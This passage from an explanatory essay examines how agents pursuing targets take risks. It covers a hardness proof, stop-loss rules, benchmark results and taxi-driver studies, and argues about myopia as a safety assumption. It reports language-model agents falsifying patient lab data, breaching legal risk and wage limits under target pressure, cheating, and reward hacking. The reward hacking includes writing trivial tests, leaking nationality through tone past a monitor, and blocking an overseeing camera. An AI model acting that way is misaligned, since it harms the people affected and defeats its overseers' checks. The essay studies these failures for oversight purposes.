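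An interruption that erases the count effectively resets the target or the risk limit. An agent with a target can then be too cautious after a loss, and an agent that has used up its risk limit can gamble again.

A pause can change behaviour even if it doesn't reset the count of elapsed time. A driver who reaches the junction after 20 minutes has 40 minutes left before the gate closes and takes the main road, which needs 30. If someone stops the driver there for 15 minutes, only 25 minutes remain, so only the shortcut can still be fast enough, and it fails 40% of the time. If the gate can stay open 15 minutes longer, the driver has no reason to switch.

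### The knapsack proof

An overseer with a complete record still has to work out which action is optimal. Xu and Mannor prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for solving it would also give one for a large class of problems that have no known polynomial-time method.

The proof starts from the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some subset of n items with values vᵢ and weights wᵢ has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W. To turn this into a target problem, let an agent visit the items in order. At each item, it can skip for a reward of 0 or gamble. A gamble pays vᵢ with probability (1/2)^wᵢ and otherwise causes a loss so large that the agent can't reach the target. The target problem is to decide whether some policy reaches V with probability at least (1/2)^W.

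The probability that the agent survives all its gambles is 1/2 raised to the total weight of the chosen items, so it is at least (1/2)^W exactly when the items weigh no more than W. If the agent survives, it reaches the target exactly when the items' values add up to at least V. The agent can therefore reach the target with probability at least (1/2)^W exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution, so a fast method for targets would also solve the knapsack problem.

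For example, suppose the target is 7 and there are three items:

| Item | Value | Weight | Chance of surviving the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1/16 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1/4 |

The best policy skips item 1 and gambles on the other two, which reaches 7 with probability 1/32. If item 3 were worth 2 instead of 3, items 2 and 3 would add up to only 6, so the best policy would gamble on items 1 and 3, with a 1/64 chance of success. This small change to the last gamble changes the first action from skipping to gambling, so nobody can predict the first action without considering everything that follows.

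The proof as written has a gap, because the probabilities can be too long to write down. A weight of one million takes 20 binary digits, but (1/2)^1,000,000 takes a million. Dividing every exponent by the sum of all the weights fixes this. Each survival probability then lies between 1/2 and 1, and short rounded values are accurate enough to distinguish a total weight of W from one of W + 1, if the required probability lies between the probabilities for those two totals. The problem is therefore still NP-hard.

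In this construction, a surviving agent's policy determines its total, so a Markov policy does as well as any other. The difficulty of computing the agent's behaviour therefore doesn't come from history dependence, and requiring the agent to ignore its running total would not reduce it.

### What the hardness means for forecasting

The recursion over state and running total solves the problem in pseudo-polynomial time, which means that, for whole-number rewards, the time depends on the size of the largest reward and not just on its number of digits. Over 50 steps with whole-dollar rewards between −100 and 100 dollars, there are at most 10,001 possible totals. If the agent counts in cents, the rewards have two more digits and there are up to 1,000,001 totals, which makes the table about 100 times as large.

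If the rewards are small whole numbers and there aren't too many states, an overseer can compute in advance the optimal action for every combination of state, time and total reward so far. In large problems, this computation is hard for both the overseer and the agent, so the agent may have to use an approximation. The optimal policy is then a less reliable guide to what the agent will do, because two approximations with similar chances of success can start with different actions.

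The hardness matters most to an overseer who knows only the agent's objective. An overseer with a copy of the agent's policy can enter the state, time and total to get the action. To forecast how often the agent will gamble, the overseer also needs to know how often each total occurs, and can estimate this by running repeated simulations.

### Stop-loss rules

People sometimes want an agent's behaviour to depend on history. Under a stop-loss rule, for example, a trader sells an investment once its loss reaches a set amount, such as 10% of the purchase price. If a share now trades at 90, a trader who bought it at 100 sells, while one who bought it at 80 keeps it. An observer who sees only the current price and each trader's holdings can't predict which trader will sell, but anyone who also knows the rule and the purchase prices can.

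*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) compares trading agents' losses with the stops, or loss limits, they declared when opening each position. It found that 97.5% of the total amount lost was within those limits, and only 1.5% of losing trades lost more than one and a half times the declared limit. The agents didn't take larger risks or trade more often after losses. They kept to a maximum of five open positions in 23 of 24 runs, but one agent exceeded it for a sustained period, so an overseer needs records of individual runs as well as averages.

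A rule with vague thresholds is much less predictable. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviews academic trading systems built on language models and finds that they rarely enforce risk control as a hard limit. One of them, FinMem, changes its risk mode after poor performance but doesn't specify how large a loss triggers the change. An overseer knows that past losses matter, but not when the system will switch modes.

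A stop on each trade also doesn't cap the total loss. If every trade can lose 2% of the current balance, ten losing trades in a row lose about 18%. The overseer needs the running total of losses as well as the rule for the next trade, as with a risk limit that resets at each stage.

### Language models in gambling games

A language model receives its target and its past results as text, and it may not follow an optimal policy for either. The target may make it take more risks regardless of past results (goal pressure), and its choices may also change with those results (history dependence). Experiments often mix these two effects.

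In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six older models played a slot machine. The model started each game with $100 and could bet or stop. Bets won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so they lost 10% on average. The models went bankrupt in 0 to 3% of games when every bet was $10, and in 5 to 72% when they could choose their own bets of $5 or more.

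In a second task, the models could leave with their money or pick one of three losing gambles. Telling them to set their own target and base their decisions on it raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while telling them to maximise their reward made almost no difference. The effect of setting a target ranged from 33 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini to 0.3 for Gemma-2-9B. Models told to set a target also chose the most volatile gamble more often, although its expected loss was the same as that of the least volatile one.

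This is evidence of pressure from a goal, for which the theory offers one possible explanation. If the target is above the current balance, leaving is certain to miss it, while even a gamble that loses money on average might reach it. But the models didn't behave like agents with a fixed target, because with a goal prompt they raised their stated target during play in 25 to 37% of games. In those games, an overseer who recorded only the first target would have the wrong one.

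The evidence on past results is harder to interpret. When the models could choose their bets, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a single loss. Part of this rise occurs because the loss shrinks the balance. A model that loses $30 out of $100 and bets $30 again is now betting 43% of its balance instead of 30%. Lee, Shin and colleagues also count every fall in the share as zero, so even bets that varied at random would produce an average increase.

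A follow-up experiment with the model LLaMA-3.1-8B gives clearer evidence that the choice after a loss matters:

| Rule for the bet | Bets again after a first loss | Average bet | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $70 | 18% | $67.8 | 2% |
| Chosen once, up to $70 | 45% | $36.6 | 5% |
| Chosen every round, up to $70 | 100% | $30.9 | 85% |
| Chosen every round, up to $100 | 100% | $31.1 | 80% |

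The model went bankrupt most often when it made smaller bets but kept playing. But choosing every round also let it change its bet after a win, and the slot-machine prompt showed the balance together with the history. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model was responding to the loss itself, its lower balance or its distance from a target.

Lee, Shin and colleagues also tested whether a model's internal state helps predict its risk-taking beyond what the game log can predict. For Gemma-2-9B, adding features of the internal state to the log raised the share of variation in risk-taking that they could predict from 14% to 20%. With a more detailed log, these features added about 4 percentage points under one way of splitting the data and close to zero under another.

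### Breaking rules to meet a target

Other experiments give language models a target they can meet only by breaking a rule. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 scenarios. In one, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. One model overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Across all scenarios, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

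Each scenario had two versions, one with an order to reach the target and one with only a description of the incentive. Since both included a target, the comparison doesn't show how often the models would break the rules without one. It also doesn't test history dependence, because the shortfall was part of each scenario and didn't come from the agent's own past results.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) varied the pressure on agents to finish their tasks. In each of its 97 workplace scenarios, the best result within the rules fell slightly short of the goal. Without extra pressure, the 12 models broke rules written in internal documents in 32.2% of runs. This rose to 43.6% when they were instructed to see the task through and an automated message sent them back to work if they stopped early. For rules stated directly by the user, the rate rose from 4.7% to 8.5%.

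In half of the cases where a model broke the rule only under pressure, it did so before receiving any automated message, so those violations can't be a reaction to being sent back to work. Because the size of the shortfall didn't vary with the agent's results, the experiment shows only the effect of pressure from a goal.

*BazaarBench* (2026) found a similar effect in a simulated marketplace. Adding sales targets and deadlines raised attempts to promise one item to several buyers from 71 to 107. The agents also made more deals, 1,921 instead of 1,457, so part of the increase may reflect more trading. The experiment added targets and deadlines together and didn't vary past results.

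### Changing the shortfall during a run

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tests a setting closer to the theory, in which the target changes while the agent works. Eight models each managed a portfolio for 30 periods, with a memory of earlier periods and a legal limit on risky positions. The return target rose every ten periods, and from period 11 the models couldn't meet it without breaking the limit. In a control group, the target stayed the same and no model broke the limit.

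| Model | Violations in one-off portfolio cases | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 0.3% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 6.6% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.0% | 0% | 20% | 45% |
| Average of all eight | 10.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 84% |

Seven of the eight models went from full compliance to a violation rate of at least 90% as soon as the target exceeded what the rules allowed. Ling and colleagues point out that a monitor watching for a gradual rise would detect most of these changes only after they had happened. The one-off cases gave little warning for GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, but they also covered deceptive reporting, so the comparison is rough.

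Not every model responded this way to every rule. In a similar test on wages, the final cost target was 2,200 yuan per worker, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. At that target, five models paid illegal wages in 47 to 100% of their decisions, while GPT-5.4, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-5 never did.

This experiment varies the shortfall by raising the target on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent has earned, so it shows that the gap to a target matters. It doesn't show that past losses matter. To separate the two, a tester could compare an agent that needs 10 more because its target rose with one that needs 10 more because it lost money. If the options and time left are the same, an optimal agent whose target stays fixed from then on acts the same way in both cases. A difference in behavior would show that the agent responds to the loss itself.

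*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) varies past results. Among the three models that cheated in its tests, repeated failure and criticism raised the rate of cheating from 68% to 86%, while the rate under a threat of shutdown was 67%. This suggests that past results matter, but the models faced failure and criticism together, so either could be the cause. The comparison was also exploratory, and the registered analysis pooled failure with the shutdown threat.

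A game with a shared target gives more direct evidence that some models respond to a running total. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players each started with 40 units and could put 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ended below 120, all players risked losing what they had kept. The prompts showed every past contribution but not the total. In one set of games, a model played with five scripted partners who always gave 4, so the pool reached 120 by the sixth round at the latest, and anything the model gave after that was wasted.

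Once the target was safe, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna each contributed at most 1.1 more units per game on average, while Qwen3-235B contributed another 8.1 and Grok 4.20 another 16.2. The first three also stopped contributing when partners who gave nothing had put the target out of reach. Past results therefore affect when these three models stop, but do not lead them to gamble when behind.

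Qwen3-235B instead acted according to the round number. In groups of two models, when the pool was exactly one round of equal contributions short of the target before the last round, it gave nothing in 92% of cases, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave nothing in 0.1%. When Qwen3-235B played with copies of itself, it skipped the last round just as often whether or not the group needed its contribution. To predict that choice, an overseer would need the round number and could ignore the running total.

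## What a target spanning several episodes does to the assumption of myopia

An overseer who predicts an agent's behaviour from its current task alone assumes that the agent's other tasks don't affect what it does now. Work on AI safety often divides an agent's activity into episodes, such as one conversation or one delivery. A myopic agent optimises only for reward in its current episode or, on a stricter definition, its current step. It has no incentive to give up current reward to hide evidence or weaken its supervision for later benefit. Some safety proposals rely on myopia so that designers don't have to recognise every harmful long-term plan.

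### Myopia as a training method

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, build a training method on the stricter definition. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its immediate reward plus the rewards it expects later. A myopic agent ignores the second part, which amounts to using a discount factor of zero. Since this alone would make it poor at long tasks, an overseer adds an approval score for each action, and the agent maximises

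immediate reward + approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only through steps the overseer expects to be useful.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary training in three tasks. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and was then rewarded for writing code that passed them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, the model earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

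In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised mentions of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

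In the third task, an agent in a simulated grid was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

The source of the approval matters. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the actual decisions of a frozen model, the hidden hints returned because the agent learned to influence that model. MONA also allows single-step hacks, such as code that simply lists the expected test answers, and it can rule out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. It doesn't guarantee that the agent has no long-term aims, since other parts of its training may have given it some.

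### A discount factor of zero may not be enough

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish absent incentives from hidden ones. An incentive for a behaviour is absent if the behaviour wouldn't improve the agent's performance, and hidden if it would but the agent's learning method doesn't lead it to act on the incentive. Changing the learning method can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the rewards stay the same.

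Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game that an agent plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1, so a myopic agent should never cooperate. Simple learners with a discount factor of zero behaved as expected, but many began to cooperate when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best.

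Q-learning sometimes failed without any such addition. In three of five runs with a discount factor of zero, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It rarely changed its action, so it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, which pays 0, and defection after defection, which pays −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it was.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This largely worked in the game but not in a simulated news recommender. Moving the learners wouldn't help with a target for total reward, because the agent would carry its running total to the next copy.

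### Why independent episodes usually make myopia harmless to assume

In the cooperation game, each action changes the next reward. Many tasks have no such link. Suppose an agent goes through n episodes, and nothing it does or experiences in one affects the options, probabilities or rewards in another. If Rᵢ is the reward in episode i, then

E[R₁ + … + Rₙ] = E[R₁] + … + E[Rₙ].

The agent's choices in episode i affect only the i-th term of the sum, so it maximises the sum by maximising each term separately, as a myopic agent does. Apart from ties, the two agents act identically in every episode, even if the episodes have different positive weights. A developer who assigns an agent thousands of unrelated tasks could therefore treat it as myopic even if its objective covers all of them.

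This no longer works if the agent maximises P(R₁ + … + Rₙ ≥ τ), because that probability doesn't split into one term per episode. The two stages of Xu and Mannor's example can serve as two episodes. In the first, the agent wins or loses 1. In the second, it chooses between the safe action a and the gamble b, which pays +1 or −2.

| What the agent wants | Second episode after a win | Second episode after a loss | Expected reward in the second episode | Chance of a total of at least 0 |
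|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most reward in the current episode | a | a | 0 | 50% |
| The highest expected total | a | a | 0 | 50% |
| At least 0 in each episode, counted separately | a | a | 0 | 50% |
| A total of at least 0 | a | b | −0.25 | 75% |

In the last row, the episodes are still independent, and only the agent's goal connects them. The agent with a separate target for each episode ignores the earlier loss, so a target alone doesn't cause the problem.

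The agent's choice can also depend on a later episode that the choice can't affect. Suppose the agent instead chooses between a and b in the first episode and needs a total of 1. If the second episode will give a reward of +1 or −1 with equal odds, a has a 50% chance of reaching the target and b has a 25% chance, so the agent chooses a. If the second episode will always give a reward of 0, a is certain to miss the target and b reaches it half the time, so the agent chooses b.

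In the original order, however, the agent that gambles after a loss has no later episode to gain from. A tester who looked only for sacrifices of present reward for future reward, as in the cooperation game, would find none. Even a strictly myopic agent would gamble if the reward for its last episode were 1 when the total reached 0, and nothing otherwise. The same can happen under MONA if approval is the agent's only reward and the overseer bases it on the chance of reaching a total of 0. In that case, b scores 0.5 after a loss and a scores 0. Myopic training removes the agent's incentive to pursue later rewards, but its current reward can still depend on the past.

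### A test across episodes

A tester can check for this difference by varying the result of earlier episodes, keeping the present episode the same, and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. In the example, only the agent with a target for the total would change its action. The tester should assign the earlier results at random, because if they came from the agents' own gambles, the agents with large losses would more often be ones that like to gamble anyway.

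Learning is the most serious confound. If b pays +1 with probability p and −2 otherwise, its expected reward is 3p − 2, which is positive when p is above 2/3. An agent that only wants reward in the present episode may switch to b if an earlier result convinces it that p is above this threshold. A tester can reduce this problem by stating p and by deciding the earlier result with a lottery unrelated to b. Learning can also hide the effect of a target. The target favours gambling after losses, but if a win makes b look more promising, learning favours gambling after wins, and the two effects could cancel out.

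The present episode also has to be the same in practice. A loss that leaves the agent with less money to bet changes its options, and a training update between episodes changes the agent itself. Even without these differences, a change in behaviour would show only that the earlier result mattered, since a person who becomes more cautious as their wealth falls would also fail the test without having any target.

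An agent whose behaviour doesn't change may still not be myopic. An agent that maximises its expected total over all episodes also passes the test, because independent episodes give it no reason to act differently. It could start to sacrifice present reward once its actions affected later episodes, so the tester also needs a test in which they do, like that of Krueger and colleagues.

The tester may also have chosen the wrong earlier results, such as a lead or a deficit so large that gambling makes no difference. An agent with a target for 100 episodes may respond to a loss only near the end, when little time remains to make it up. And an agent may ignore a reported loss if it doesn't believe the loss counts towards its real total. The language-model experiments described earlier mostly varied targets and results within a single run, so they provide little evidence about what models carry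 from one episode to the next.

### What has to change between episodes

A boundary between episodes has to reset the target as well as the running total. Suppose the first episode ends in a loss with probability 0.6, and the designer deletes the result but keeps the agent's target of 0 for the two episodes combined. The agent then reaches the target 40% of the time if it always takes a and 50% of the time if it always takes b, so it gambles in every run. Its behaviour no longer depends on the first result, but a myopic agent would still behave differently. Deleting the total achieves nothing if the agent can work it out from saved files or an account balance.

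A full reset defeats the purpose of a risk limit that covers several episodes, because the risk then adds up as it did in the five-stage task. A designer has to choose between an agent that treats each episode separately and one that keeps a limit across all of them.

Discounting weakens the first episode's influence on the choice in the second but doesn't remove it. Suppose the reward in the second episode counts only γ times as much as the reward in the first. After a loss, b gives a better chance than a exactly when the target is above −1 and at most −1 + γ. This range has width γ, so it shrinks as the discount gets steeper and vanishes only when γ is zero. The loss still counts in full, but making up a shortfall takes 1/γ times as much reward in the second episode, so the second episode can do so less often.

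An agent could instead discount the past, for example by halving the weight of all earlier results after each episode. After ten episodes, a loss of 1 would count for only about 0.001. That could still change the agent's action if it would otherwise have met its target exactly, because even a tiny shortfall counts as failure.

Farquhar and colleagues also consider a fixed horizon, under which the agent gives full weight to rewards within the next few steps and, unlike with discounting, none to later ones. Later rewards can still influence the agent indirectly, because they shape what it will do within the horizon. A fixed horizon also does not reset any total the agent carries over from the past.

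### How far back cab drivers count

Research on taxi drivers shows how hard it is to tell whether people work towards a target and over what period. Drivers can choose when to stop, and their hourly earnings vary. In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Camerer, Babcock and colleagues found that drivers in two of three samples worked significantly fewer hours when their wages were higher. For inexperienced drivers, the wage elasticity of hours averaged about −1, so a 10% higher wage went with about 10% fewer hours and roughly the same income. Drivers who planned over a whole month could earn more in the same hours by working longer on good days and stopping early on bad ones. Camerer and colleagues proposed that drivers instead aim for a certain income each day.

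Henry Farber challenged this explanation. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?* (2005), he examined the decision to stop after each trip and argued that hours worked should matter much more than income earned. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014), he used the city's electronic records for 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers tended to work more when they could earn more, whether or not they had expected the increase. Some signs of targets remained, since about a third of day-shift drivers and a seventh of night-shift drivers still had negative elasticities.

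Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, looked at when drivers had earned their money. Their data for 2013 cover 5.8 million shifts by more than 37,000 drivers. After 8.5 hours of work, a driver who had just finished a trip had a 13.2% chance of stopping. An extra 10% in earnings, about $26, raised that chance by 3%, or 0.4 percentage points. The effect depended strongly on the hour in which the driver had earned the extra money:

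| Hour in which the driver earned the extra $26 | Relative change in the chance of stopping after 8.5 hours |
|---|---|
| First to fourth | Between −0.4% and 1.0%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Fifth | 3.6% |
| Sixth | 4.9% |
| Seventh | 7.9% |
| Eighth | 10.2% |

With a fixed daily target, a dollar would have the same effect on a driver's decision to stop no matter when in the day the driver earned it. Thakral and Tô propose that drivers compare their income with an expectation that adjusts to what they have earned. In their model, the expectation adjusts by about 40% of an earnings surprise within an hour and 90% within four hours. The previous day's earnings had no significant effect on stopping.

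The confounds of the test across episodes apply here too. A driver who has just earned a lot may be tired, so Thakral and Tô also used the speed of nearby taxis to isolate differences in earnings caused by traffic. They still found an effect of recent earnings, though the estimate was less precise. They also found that high hourly wages tend to persist, which should encourage drivers to keep working.

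Buchholz, Shum and Xu (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Dependence*, explain the recency pattern without a target. Using 27.8 million trips from the summer of 2012, they found that a long, well-paid trip from Manhattan to an outer borough tends to leave the driver where passengers are scarce. High recent earnings therefore tend to coincide with poor prospects, which makes stopping sensible. Their model of forward-looking drivers reproduces this pattern. It also reproduces the negative elasticities that Camerer and colleagues found, because drivers take more breaks late in a shift, which lowers average hourly earnings on long shifts.

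The two findings about prospects are compatible. Thakral and Tô compared wages using averages across drivers, which can't show what happens to one driver after a trip to Queens. But they also controlled for the neighbourhood where each trip ended, and still found the effect among trips that stayed within Manhattan, so outer-borough trips are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Studies with more random changes in income have conflicting results. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* used cancelled bookings and missing passengers in Singapore as unexpected changes in earnings, and its results support the idea that drivers have income targets. Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2014), in *Toward an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labor Supply*, tested the idea with market vendors in India and rejected it. Thakral and Tô reply that an experiment like this one, which gave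 people unexpected money in the morning, can miss a reference point that adjusts during the day.

If a target or expectation does influence drivers, these studies concern the period over which they count their income. The drivers in Thakral and Tô's data would pass the test if each episode were a day, because yesterday's earnings don't affect when they stop today, but they would fail it if each episode were an hour. This doesn't show that drivers maximise the probability of reaching a threshold. They choose how long to work, not which gamble to take, so the data don't show whether they would accept worse odds when behind. In Thakral and Tô's model, each dollar short of the expected income counts as a loss and each dollar above it still has value, whereas an agent with a fixed target cares only whether it reaches the target. A driver with a fixed target would also keep working while it was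 within reach, but *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (Farber, 2008) estimates that most shifts end before the driver reaches the reference income.
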